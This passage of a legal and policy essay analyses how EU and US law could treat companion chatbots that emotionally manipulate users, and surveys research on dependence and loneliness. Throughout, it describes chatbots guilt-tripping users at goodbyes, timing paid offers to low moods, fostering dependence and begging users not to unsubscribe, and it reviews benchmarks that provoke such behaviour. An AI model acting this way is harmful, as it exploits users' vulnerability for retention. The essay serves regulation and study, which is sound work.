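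Article 9(c) covers a trader who exploits a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement", whether or not the consumer belongs to a particular group. The trader must be aware of the misfortune or circumstance and use it to influence the consumer's decision about the product. This is the closest EU consumer law comes to protecting people in a passing state of mind.

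However, Article 9(c) is only one factor in deciding whether a company used harassment, coercion or undue influence. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde conclude that aiming advertising at people in distress is probably not enough without pressure. They think a company may advertise a book about sleeping better to people who are awake at night, but that repeating the advertisement through the night could be aggressive. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice looked for pressure that makes a consumer uncomfortable and confuses her thinking about the decision.

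By that standard, a single offer timed to a low mood is unlikely to count as aggressive, while nightly guilt-tripping messages are more likely to. An authority could instead challenge the offer under the UCPD's general clause, which prohibits practices contrary to professional diligence. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde think that clause could cover advertising that exploits teenagers' stress, but they call this uncharted territory.

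### When software infers that a user is distressed

Whether the trader was "aware" is fairly easy to decide if the user types that her mother died on Sunday, because the trader has received that information much as if she had put it in a letter. The question is harder if she never mentions the death and the software infers from her messages that she is grieving.

The company would argue that awareness means knowledge in a person's mind. Article 5(3) of the directive uses an objective test of foreseeability, so lawmakers could have used one in Article 9(c) too. An inference is also only a probability, and an ordinary language model may contain no labelled record of it. The company could cite *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), a copyright case in which the Court of Justice held that automatically indexing videos and recommending them to users did not by itself give a platform specific knowledge of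 illegal ones.

The authority would compare the chatbot with a shop assistant who notices that a customer is crying and uses this to sell her something. The shop would be responsible even if its owner was elsewhere, and a company should still be responsible if it replaces the assistant with software. *YouTube and Cyando* is also distinguishable, because it concerned other people's uploads and a rule that shields platforms from liability for them, whereas here the company's own system infers the user's emotional state and acts on it.

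Singapore's Court of Appeal addressed software and knowledge more directly in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Automated programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known and intended. That approach would help a company whose model had learned on its own to respond to distress, but would count against one that built a distress detector to time its offers. The decision does not bind European courts, and it concerned deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input.

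The authority's argument is stronger if the company designed the system to detect distress, or stored a record of users' distress and used it to sell to them. If the model merely learned to treat sad people differently, it is hard to describe the company as "aware", and the authority would be safer relying on the foreseeability test in Article 5(3).

### The audience in American law

American law has no equivalent list for deceptive practices. The FTC can apply the group standard it uses for children or the terminally ill to any audience a company targets. In a case about land sales, for example, the agency considered how sophisticated the intended buyers were.

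Anyone can become terminally ill, so recently bereaved people could presumably count as an audience too. The difficulty is showing that the company aimed the practice at them. That would be easy if the company advertised its chatbot as a comfort to mourners. If it sold to everyone and its software timed offers for when users were sad, the FTC would have to argue that the software was selecting an audience one person at a time.

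Susceptibility can also matter to the unfairness test. The FTC's 1980 policy statement gives the example of sellers who exert undue influence over seriously ill cancer patients by promoting fraudulent cures. The agency could argue that a grieving user was less able to avoid an injury, but it would still need to prove the injury was substantial.

### Vulnerability that develops during use

Scholars of "digital vulnerability" think both ways of classifying people miss part of the problem. They argue that any consumer can become vulnerable online, because companies design the environment, observe how she behaves in it and adjust it accordingly. In one version of this argument, which Ondrejová describes, the same person moves between "average" and "particularly vulnerable" as the context and the company's practices change. An authority would then need to examine what the company could do to the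 user as well as who she was.

Teo and colleagues apply a similar idea to companion chatbots. They argue that existing laws protect people by group, capacity or context, which lawmakers have to identify in advance. The vulnerabilities they call "emergent" develop during the relationship. For instance, a user may start looking after the chatbot's supposed needs at the expense of her own. Once she depends on the relationship, the company can change it, end it or raise the price.

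When the woman in our example signed up, she may have been an average consumer. Six months later, she may be easily influenced by this chatbot but as careful as ever about everything else she buys. Neither the AI Act's groups nor a "specific misfortune" describes her condition well. Undue influence under the UCPD is still the closest fit.

Teo and colleagues acknowledge that many people benefit from these relationships, and they call for long-term studies of how the vulnerabilities develop. They describe well what could go wrong, but do not yet provide a test that a company could apply before releasing a product.

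One of the main objections to protecting temporary states is that a company can set an age limit but cannot know at sign-up which customers will later be grieving. Ondrejová argues that an open-ended list of vulnerabilities also reduces legal certainty and leads to inconsistent decisions across countries. The law firm Browne Jacobson, writing for British retailers, notes that a test that includes mental and physical health covers a very large proportion of the population. If nearly every customer counts as vulnerable, the category gives a company little guidance about whom to treat differently.

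A state-based test could also discourage supportive responses. If detecting distress creates liability, the product with the least legal risk is one that ignores distress, which could be dangerous for a suicidal user. This is a good reason not to penalise detection itself, and Article 9(c) does not. It applies when a company uses a misfortune to influence a user's decision about its product, so a chatbot may comfort a grieving user or suggest that she call her sister. Some cases would remain difficult, because an invitation to keep talking can both comfort her and increase retention.

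*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) proposes prohibiting undisclosed promotional content in emotional or relational conversations, whatever the user's state. This rule avoids the need to classify users. It would cover the mood-timed offer if the chatbot presented it as ordinary conversation. It would be less useful against guilt messages, which do not advertise anything.

### One user in three situations

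Suppose the example assistant behaves as before and only the user's circumstances change. Even if she qualifies as vulnerable, an authority still has to prove the other parts of its case.

If she is 15, the exploitation ban and Article 5(3) both protect her because of her age. The company's best argument is that its chatbot responds to lonely people of every age, since the manipulation ban is preferred under paragraph 125 of the Guidelines when a practice works regardless of the user's particular vulnerability. The authority would answer with paragraph 105, which describes children as particularly prone to forming attachments to AI. Article 9(c) adds little, because her age is not a misfortune. Under the FTC's test, the authority would have to show that the company aimed its practices at teenagers, which is harder if she lied about her age to use an adult service.

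An adult diagnosed with depression does not automatically have a disability. In *HK Danmark* (2013), an employment case, the Court of Justice held that an illness can amount to a disability if it causes a long-term limitation that hinders participation in working life. If the same reasoning applied here, someone with years of recurrent depression would be more likely to count as having a disability than someone recovering from one short episode.

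The chatbot must also be exploiting the depression, although the company may know only that her mood is often low. Paragraph 110 of the Guidelines, which discusses proxies in the context of poverty, distinguishes accidental bias from targeting a characteristic, such as a postcode, that closely correlates with a protected one. Six months of sad evenings is a much better proxy for depression than a single evening, which is a poor one. Ondrejová counts depression as a mental infirmity under the UCPD, so Article 5(3) of that directive is more promising. Article 9(c) could apply if the depression was serious enough to impair her judgment and the company was aware of it.

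If the user is recently bereaved, the exploitation ban probably does not apply. Paragraph 109 mentions "grievances or loneliness" but not bereavement, though its reasoning about situations that any person may experience covers bereavement too. The ban could apply if the death left the user heavily in debt and the chatbot exploited that debt. Whether Article 5(3) applies depends on whether grief counts as an infirmity or, if it does not, whether the article's list of vulnerabilities is open. Foreseeability should be easier to show, because Figueroa identifies mourning and remembrance as one of the main uses of artificial companions.

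Article 9(c) fits her case best, since a death in the family is plainly a specific misfortune. The authority would still need to show that the death impaired her judgment and that the company knew of it and applied pressure.

| Test | 15-year-old | Adult with diagnosed depression | Recently bereaved adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, exploitation ban | Probably protected, if the chatbot exploits her age | Disputed: duration, and whether low mood is a proxy | Probably not protected |
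| AI Act, manipulation ban | Possible, with proof of technique and impairment | Possible, with the same proof | Possible, with the same proof |
| UCPD, Article 5(3) | Protected, if the company could foresee teenage users | Probably protected | Disputed: whether grief counts |
| UCPD, Article 9(c) | Unlikely to help | Disputed: gravity and awareness | Strong if she told the chatbot; disputed if it inferred her grief |
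| FTC, deception test | Judged as a teenager if the company aimed at teenagers | Disputed: whether choosing users by mood is aiming at an audience | Disputed for the same reason, unless the company marketed to mourners |

Medical evidence could show how long the depression had lasted. An authority could test whether low mood was a proxy for depression by comparing how often the chatbot sent guilt messages to users with and without depression. A large difference would support a finding of exploitation, although a court would still have to decide whether a proxy the model had learned by itself was enough.

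The UCPD disputes need a ruling from the Court of Justice. A case about a bereaved customer could settle whether Article 5(3)'s list is closed and whether "infirmity" includes grief. It could also settle what "aware" means, but only if the customer had never mentioned her loss and the company's records showed that its software inferred it and changed an offer as a result. In the United States, the FTC would need a contested judgment against a company that advertised to everyone but let its software target people when they were sad.

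## Significant harm: what is known about dependence on chatbots

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits manipulative AI only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In paragraph 134 of its Guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Article 5 lists subliminal techniques, and the chatbot changes what people do, but its users suffer only temporary discomfort and their health improves.

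The case against the example assistant may therefore depend on whether an authority can prove serious harm. The authority could prove that the company meant to make the woman feel guilty and that the guilt kept her talking, but still lose because it could not show that this seriously harmed her.

### How serious the harm must be

The Act does not define significant harm. The Commission takes its criteria from other EU laws, citing two judgments about protected natural sites, one of them on cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea. It lists these considerations in paragraph 92:

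- **Severity:** how bad the harm is, judged by objective and observable effects.
- **Context and cumulative effects:** the existing situation, and what many actions do in combination.
- **Scale and intensity:** how strong the effects are and how many people they reach.
- **Vulnerability:** whether the people affected, such as children, are more susceptible to harm.
- **Duration and reversibility:** lasting or irreversible harm usually qualifies, while brief and reversible effects count for less unless they happen often.

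These factors suit a slow-moving relationship fairly well. The Commission also accepts that psychological harm can build up before anyone notices it (paragraph 88). But Saar argues in *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act* that risks which develop through long interaction may be impossible to identify at launch and may never reach the threshold for a ban. She would rather classify such chatbots as high-risk systems. The risk is hard to spot at launch, but the ban also covers the continued use of a system, and by then the company may have months of evidence.

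The number of people affected matters only up to a point, because paragraph 91 requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". A company that makes a million people very slightly lonelier would therefore probably not breach the ban for that reason alone.

An authority must also consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and must exclude causes beyond the company's knowledge and control. The Commission wants authorities to judge this objectively, using accepted scientific and technical criteria (paragraph 94). Published research on chatbots therefore matters as evidence both of harm and of what a careful company should have known.

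### Whether dependence is itself the harm

The Commission would probably ban one of its two example companion apps and allow the other, because unhealthy dependence is reasonably likely only in the first. But the Guidelines are unclear about whether dependence is itself a significant harm or only something that can lead to one. The paragraph on the harmful app describes dependence that may lead to suicidal behaviour. The paragraph on the lawful app lists "unhealthy attachment and dependency" alongside serious psychological and physical harms. Paragraph 116, on children, includes dependency among the psychological harms.

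If dependence counts as significant harm, an authority might need to show only that the woman could not reasonably stop using the chatbot. Otherwise, it would also have to prove a further injury, such as depression. The safest reading is that dependence counts when it seriously damages someone's health or daily life, because the Act requires the harm to be significant. The proposed KIDS Act would avoid this problem for minors by making likely dependency enough.

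Users can be strongly attached to a chatbot without being unhealthily dependent on it. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* describes four signs of attachment that Julian De Freitas, who led the farewell study, sees in users of AI companions. They want to stay close to the companion, are distressed when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to get on with their lives. Someone can show all four signs and be doing well. De Freitas distinguishes this kind of attachment from dysfunctional attachment, which may develop when a companion responds inconsistently, for instance after an abrupt update. A chatbot that is affectionate one night and reproachful the next might have a similar effect, but this is a hypothesis.

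### How other laws treat emotional injury

The UCPD has no significant-harm threshold, as the Commission notes in paragraph 136. A practice can breach the directive without causing emotional injury, and one that causes such injury is a breach only if it was also likely to distort a transactional decision.

The FTC's unfairness test requires substantial injury, though small losses to many people can qualify. In its 1980 policy statement, the agency said emotional effects would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Its example was an advertisement that offended some viewers' tastes, which is very different from months of depression. The agency also said emotional effects might count in extreme cases with clear, tangible injury, which it compared to debt collectors' harassing late-night phone calls. Because the agency separately recognised unwarranted health and safety risks, it would do better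 to base a chatbot case on illness or self-harm than on sadness.

The AI Act covers psychological harm but requires the effect on individuals to be significant. Under its unfairness test, the FTC can add up small injuries but usually disregards emotional ones. Neither the Act nor the test deals well with a product that makes a great many people slightly lonelier, the kind of effect recent experiments can best detect.

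### Whether chatbots make people more or less lonely

Some experiments have found clear short-term benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and three co-authors report that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. Sasin, a business school, adds in a summary of the research with the same title that a week of daily use helped, that lonelier people benefited more, and that the effect was temporary. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers limit their conclusion to momentary loneliness over a day or a week.

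Evidence of benefit also comes from outside those experiments. Nearly 1,000 older adults in a New York pilot used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. But a decline in loneliness over time does not show that the chatbot caused it. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, cites stronger evidence from controlled clinical settings, where therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. Those chatbots were built to treat people, so the results are weak evidence about a product tuned to retain users.

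Other trials have found that chatbots gave no benefit for loneliness. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 new students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). In a 21-day trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with playing word games.

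The largest trial, reported in Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), found harm. It sampled 12,365 French adults, according to Osmonbekov, and asked half of them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Compared with this control group, those who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate dinner alone more often. They also found their conversations more pleasant, so enjoyment is not good evidence that a chatbot is harmless.

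The size of that trial makes a chance result less likely, but even small effects could be statistically significant. Fréget and colleagues calculated in their registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, that the trial could reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). A change of that size would be barely noticeable in one person, though it could matter across a country.

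In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 American ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. In a survey of 442 participants two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Participants' emotional state and broader psychological well-being showed no clear change.

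A difference of 0.10 standard deviations would move an average person past about 4 per cent of the population. But most participants did not use ChatGPT for companionship. Some 84 per cent used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that when they were without AI, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. The finding shows that a chatbot can displace human contact without manipulating anyone. This is a problem for an authority enforcing the AI Act, which covers only harm that follows from the banned technique.

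The findings of benefit and harm do not necessarily conflict. A conversation with a chatbot can comfort someone at the time, but if it becomes a habit, it can leave them with fewer plans a month later. Goutbeek adds that the effect depends largely on what the chatbot replaces, since losing an hour with friends is worse than losing an hour of scrolling alone. The company could legitimately rely on any benefit to its user, because the Commission weighs discomfort against benefits in its smoking example.

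### Whether the chatbot's design makes a difference

In the best-known trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people using ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

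The paper's first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had different main findings, so summaries based on it are out of date. In the revised analysis, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, and every group had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more.

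In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the design itself. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which changed how much personality, simulated emotion and interest in the user it expressed. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

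The relationship-seeking versions of the model increased participants' sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the versions that avoided a relationship. They also increased interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points. But they made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on either.

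Discussing emotional matters rather than politics left participants with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations. Those who discussed emotional matters were no worse off than people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned participants between the two trials. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have deprived participants of a benefit they could have had from other conversations, without harming them directly.

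Goutbeek argues that the benefits and harms of AI companions depend on their design. The evidence supports this for attachment, but not yet for lasting harm to well-being. Four weeks may be too short to detect such harm, and Kirk and colleagues studied a general population in a carefully monitored setting, so vulnerable users could still be seriously harmed over a longer period.

No study described here separates the effect of a chatbot adapting to a user's emotions from the effect of using a chatbot at all. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, memory and topic, but all their versions could respond to the mood of a message, as language models normally do. The three-version experiment outlined earlier could separate the two effects if researchers also measured well-being.

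### What happens over a year

Most longer studies have observed people rather than assigning them to use a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who initially used the chatbot more intensively, sought more companionship or confided in it more did not have significantly lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use.

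The researchers did find small indirect associations, of −0.02 to −0.03 in standardised units, between initial chatbot use and later well-being. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who used the chatbot more at follow-up had lower well-being. Less time with other people accounted for much of this second link. But the researchers measured all three in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the follow-up, and they may have fared differently.

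Causation could run both ways. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), the findings suggest that loneliness leads people to seek companionship from chatbots and that this use may later make them lonelier. If so, a company could have made a customer lonelier even if she was already lonely when she subscribed.

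Crédoc, a French research centre, found that 23 per cent of people under 40 in France used AI for psychological support, friendship or romance. People who used AI in these ways had more active social lives than average but remained lonely. An authority should therefore not assume that a user's emotional relationship with a chatbot has replaced their social life.

### A small average can hide serious harm

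Suppose a chatbot makes five of every 100 users lonelier by two standard deviations, a very large change, and has no effect on the other 95. The average increase is 0.10 standard deviations, the same size as the effect Zhao and colleagues found. The average would be the same if all 100 users became lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, but then nobody would have suffered much. The first pattern could support a case under the AI Act, but the second probably could not.

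There is good reason to look for a badly affected minority of users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest emotional cues.

Kirk and colleagues looked for such a minority by comparing how much each participant liked the AI with how sad they felt when conversations ended. For 23 per cent of participants, sadness grew while liking fell, which the researchers considered a sign of developing dependency. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of one that avoided relationships. The estimate rose to one additional person for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional rather than political.

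Those are large numbers for a product with millions of users, but the pattern is not a diagnosis. Someone could show it and still sleep well, see friends and stop using the chatbot easily. The study is therefore evidence that companies can foresee dependence, but it does not establish that one user in 11 suffers significant harm.

It is also unclear how common a serious harm must be before it is "reasonably likely". A harm that affects one user in 500 is unlikely to affect any particular user but almost certain to affect someone among 100,000. In its example of the well-being chatbot that encourages dangerous exercise, the Commission considers it enough that "certain users" can be expected to follow the advice (paragraph 84). This suggests a foreseeable minority is enough, but the Commission does not say how small that minority can be.

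### The six-month relationship

Several of the Commission's factors favour the woman in our example. She was lonely to begin with, the guilt messages came repeatedly, and the relationship lasted six months. Her loss of contact with friends may also be hard to reverse. The company could answer that participants in Zhao and colleagues' study saw more people after only two weeks without AI, but few of them had used it as a confidant.

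The evidence is weakest on the severity of the harm. An authority that knows only that a user talks to the chatbot every night and sees her friends less has evidence of possible dependence, but probably not of significant harm. The published averages do not supply the missing evidence, and some evidence suggests that the chatbot may comfort her on nights when she would otherwise have been alone.

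Her case could meet the threshold if she developed lasting depression, began to harm herself, or repeatedly tried to stop using the chatbot and failed while her work and sleep suffered. The authority would also need evidence that the manipulation contributed to the harm. If she had simply preferred a pleasant, always-available chatbot to her friends, that would not show a breach of the manipulation ban, even if the outcome were just as sad.

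Evidence about other users could show that such harm was reasonably likely before it happened to her. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a well-designed trial compared two versions of a chatbot that differed only in how they responded to goodbyes. Over six months, 3 in 100 lonely subscribers developed depression requiring treatment when the chatbot accepted their goodbyes, compared with 5 in 100 when it made them feel guilty. The guilt messages would then have caused two additional cases of serious illness per 100 users. That should meet the significant-harm test, especially if the company knew the result and kept the messages.

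For a 15-year-old, less severe effects could count as significant harm. The Commission says that a risk of harm acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children (paragraph 115), and that losing face-to-face contact may harm their development (paragraph 116). An authority might therefore succeed with evidence that the chatbot was disrupting a teenager's friendships and social development, even if she had not become clinically depressed.

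## Proof: how an authority could show emotional manipulation

Suppose the woman in our example complains to a consumer authority and attaches a screenshot of the chatbot saying that the nights are long without her. The screenshot is evidence that the chatbot said this once, but it does not show how often the chatbot says it, whether other users get the same message, or whether her low mood influenced what the chatbot said.

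A screenshot is often enough to show manipulation in a fixed interface, and researchers can reproduce the design exactly. *SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) inserted pre-ticked boxes, hidden costs and other dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites, then compared how well 29 people and five AI agents avoided them.

A chatbot's replies vary with the user, her history and her mood. An investigator who opens an account in December to check a message from June would be posing as a different user, and the company may have changed the model since June, so a harmless reply would prove very little.

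### The records an authority would need

The company's own records could answer most of the questions that the screenshot leaves open.

| Record | What it could show | Main EU power to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What the chatbot said at each goodbye, and how long she stayed | Her own access request, or a data protection authority's order, under the GDPR |
| Stored emotional inferences | Whether the system had marked her as lonely before it sent a plea or an offer | The same |
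| System instructions | Whether a person told the chatbot to discourage goodbyes | Document demand under EU market surveillance law |
| Training rewards | Whether training favoured retention, so that the pleas were not "incidental" | The same; also the AI Act's documentation duties for general-purpose models |
| Product-test results | Whether the pleas changed what users did, and what the company knew | Document demand by a consumer authority |
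| Retention figures | Whether any effect reached renewals and revenue | The same |

Product tests would probably be the most valuable evidence. If the company had given half its subscribers a version with guilt messages and the other half one without, it would already have run the randomised comparison that the material distortion test calls for. The results would also show what its managers knew, as Amazon's internal documents did. Retention figures alone are much weaker evidence, since a price cut can also raise subscriptions.

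Logs from many users can show patterns, but it is hard to tell what caused them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real users' conversations and found that when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to flirt.

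Stored emotional inferences may not exist even for a chatbot that responds to her moods, so their absence does not clear the company.

### How far the legal powers reach

EU consumer authorities investigating cross-border infringements can demand any relevant document or data, inspect premises and make test purchases under a cover identity. Authorities enforcing the AI Act have similar powers under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, including access to embedded software when they need it to check compliance.

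The AI Act's strongest powers of access, which cover training data and, under stricter conditions, source code, apply only to high-risk systems. Its duty to build in automatic logging has the same limit. A companion chatbot that works from typed text will usually not be high-risk. The GDPR also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so the company may have lawfully deleted the June conversations before anyone complained.

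There is a similar gap for training rewards. The provider of a general-purpose model must document what it designed the model to optimise for, and the Commission's AI Office can request that document. But a companion company that only lightly tunes another firm's model does not normally become its provider, so it does not normally have this duty. Because the reward for retaining users is probably in the tuning, the authority would have to rely on its general power to demand documents.

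A data protection authority can order a company to hand over all the personal data and information the authority needs for its work. The woman can also ask the company for a copy of her own data, including what it has inferred about her. This is the easiest first step, and she can take it without an authority.

In the United States, the FTC can seek all six records through a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that requires documents, written answers or testimony. If the company refuses, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports on their practices, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of a violation. Neither power can produce test results if the company never tested its farewells.

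### Reading other people's confidences

Chat logs are the best evidence of emotional manipulation, but also the most private. If a chatbot is someone's main confidant, its logs will contain details of her health, her sex life and the troubles of friends who never agreed to have them recorded. In a survey cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 82 per cent of participants rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. If an authority collected 100,000 such conversations to protect users, many of those users would hate it.

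Removing names from chat logs only partly protects users' privacy. In the copyright litigation between news publishers and OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. De-identification may work tolerably well when the purpose is to find copied articles. But six months of one woman's conversations about her divorce, her job and her sister in Leeds could identify her without a name.

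An authority could start with the complainant's logs, with her permission, and have the company use its own servers to count retention appeals across other accounts. Investigators would see totals and a small sample for checking. They would have to specify the counting method themselves, because the company has an interest in defining an appeal narrowly.

Monitoring could also take place on the user's own device. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their warning tool on an openly available model so that a later version could run locally. Volunteers could then report how many appeals they received without sending anyone the conversations. The prototype, however, sent the text to a server run by the researchers.

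### What tests from outside have found

Outside testers don't need the company's cooperation or real users' private information. But most large studies have tested the underlying models rather than the products people subscribe to.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early study, tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to provoke manipulative behaviour. Three other models, used as judges, flagged dark patterns in 48 per cent of the exchanges. In the "user retention" category, which meant fostering a false sense of friendship, the average rate was 77 per cent, and individual models ranged from 41 per cent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 97 per cent (Llama 3 70B). Those models are now obsolete, and each exchange was a single question and answer, so the study could not show how pressure builds up over a conversation.

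In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns, with another model playing the user. On 12 measures of behaviour that fosters emotional dependence, the models avoided the behaviour in only 35 per cent of conversations. They did worst on messages that may solicit further interaction, which they avoided in one of the 60 conversations (1.7 per cent) used for that measure across the ten models.

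Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that their failure rates, including the 98 per cent figure for clinging to users, do not estimate how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures and to change tactics when the model resisted. In one conversation, Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding. It presented itself as a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation" only after the user pressed the comparison with her sister. The researchers also tested models without the instructions, memory and safeguards of a finished product. If the example assistant's company added its retention tuning to another company's model, a test of the original model would not detect that tuning.

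Researchers who test finished apps avoid that problem but usually work on a much smaller scale. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) used the same script in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025, recording every screen before and after they paid for a subscription. They counted 276 dark patterns, many of them familiar, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross. They also told each chatbot that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go, Linky's and Replika's asked them to explain, HiWaifu's walked away, and Paradot's replied with a picture of a blank face.

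These replies are more useful to a consumer authority than replies to an ordinary goodbye, because ending a subscription is clearly a decision about a product. But each app received the message once, from a new user, and Rauh and colleagues do not present the replies as a systematic test.

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC ran a longer test, which gave the chatbots more time to collect information about their users. Over six weeks, testers played a man looking for a girlfriend on Replika, a woman seeking advice about a violent relationship on Character.AI, and a teenager on Snapchat's My AI. The conversations lasted about half an hour and had no fixed script. Replika increasingly prompted the tester to subscribe at moments of high emotional or sexual engagement. Character.AI sent emails and follow-up messages after a period of inactivity. My AI did not push its paid version at vulnerable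 moments.

The Replika finding is the closest outside testing has come to showing conduct (b), the offer timed to a low mood, but it has a simpler explanation. Replika kept selfies, voice messages and sexual content behind a paywall, so a tester who became more intimate with the character would have reached the paywall more often, whatever the software inferred about his feelings. Because each persona used only one chatbot, the tests also cannot separate the effect of the product from that of the person using it.

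The experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggests that an authority relying on complaints would miss a great deal of manipulation. Participants flagged only 4 per cent of the flattering turns, yet followed the recommendation 77 per cent of the time after flattery. Brief warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced overall compliance with the recommendations by 18 percentage points, but did not make participants any better at spotting the manipulation.

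### Simulated users and model judges

A language model can simulate a thousand distressed users in an afternoon, but simulated users differ from real ones. They reply whenever prompted, never get bored and have no friends to lose. Ten experts reviewed 86 of the ImpactBench conversations and rated the simulated user somewhat or very realistic in 81 per cent of them. However, sounding realistic for six turns is much easier than representing someone who has relied on a chatbot for six months.

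Using models to score chatbots' replies could cause more trouble in court. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) ran 800 conversations in which a simulated user either became increasingly attached to the chatbot or, in matched controls, did not. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, then scored every reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment. Their scores were well correlated and ranked the eight tested chatbots in almost the same order. But on 10 of 24 planned comparisons with the controls, one model's scores showed a statistically significant increase and the other's did not. In seven of those 10, the two sets of scores also differed on the direction of the effect.

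The cause seems to have been a rule that scored ordinary sympathy as neutral, a 1, when a user was openly distressed. The rule was meant to keep a chatbot from looking manipulative merely for being kind, but GPT-5.2 apparently applied it to all replies. GPT-5.2 gave a score of 0 to only 9 per cent of replies, compared with 52 per cent for Claude, so its scores had much less room to differ between the groups.

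Human judges are better, but they also disagree. In ImpactBench, the majority view of outside experts matched the model judge in 83 per cent of cases, but the experts agreed with one another only 44 to 73 per cent of the time on the four measures that several of them reviewed. Judges agree more often when the categories are narrow. In a study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, two people checked 150 turns without knowing which ones were scripted to be manipulative, and they agreed on 91 per cent. An authority should define a retention appeal tightly, have people code at least a large sample, and publish the definition with the result.

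### A test with matched conversations

To test whether the example assistant makes retention appeals more often to distressed users, an authority could write pairs of short conversations that differ only in whether the user sounds distressed. The user's lines are fixed in advance, whatever the assistant replies, and both versions end with the same goodbye. Testers use new accounts and run the conversations in random order during the same week, so that a model update cannot explain the result. Coders then see only the replies to the goodbyes and record whether each contains a retention appeal.

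The number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of goodbyes that meet an appeal in the distressed and neutral groups. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent when there is no real difference. The value 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

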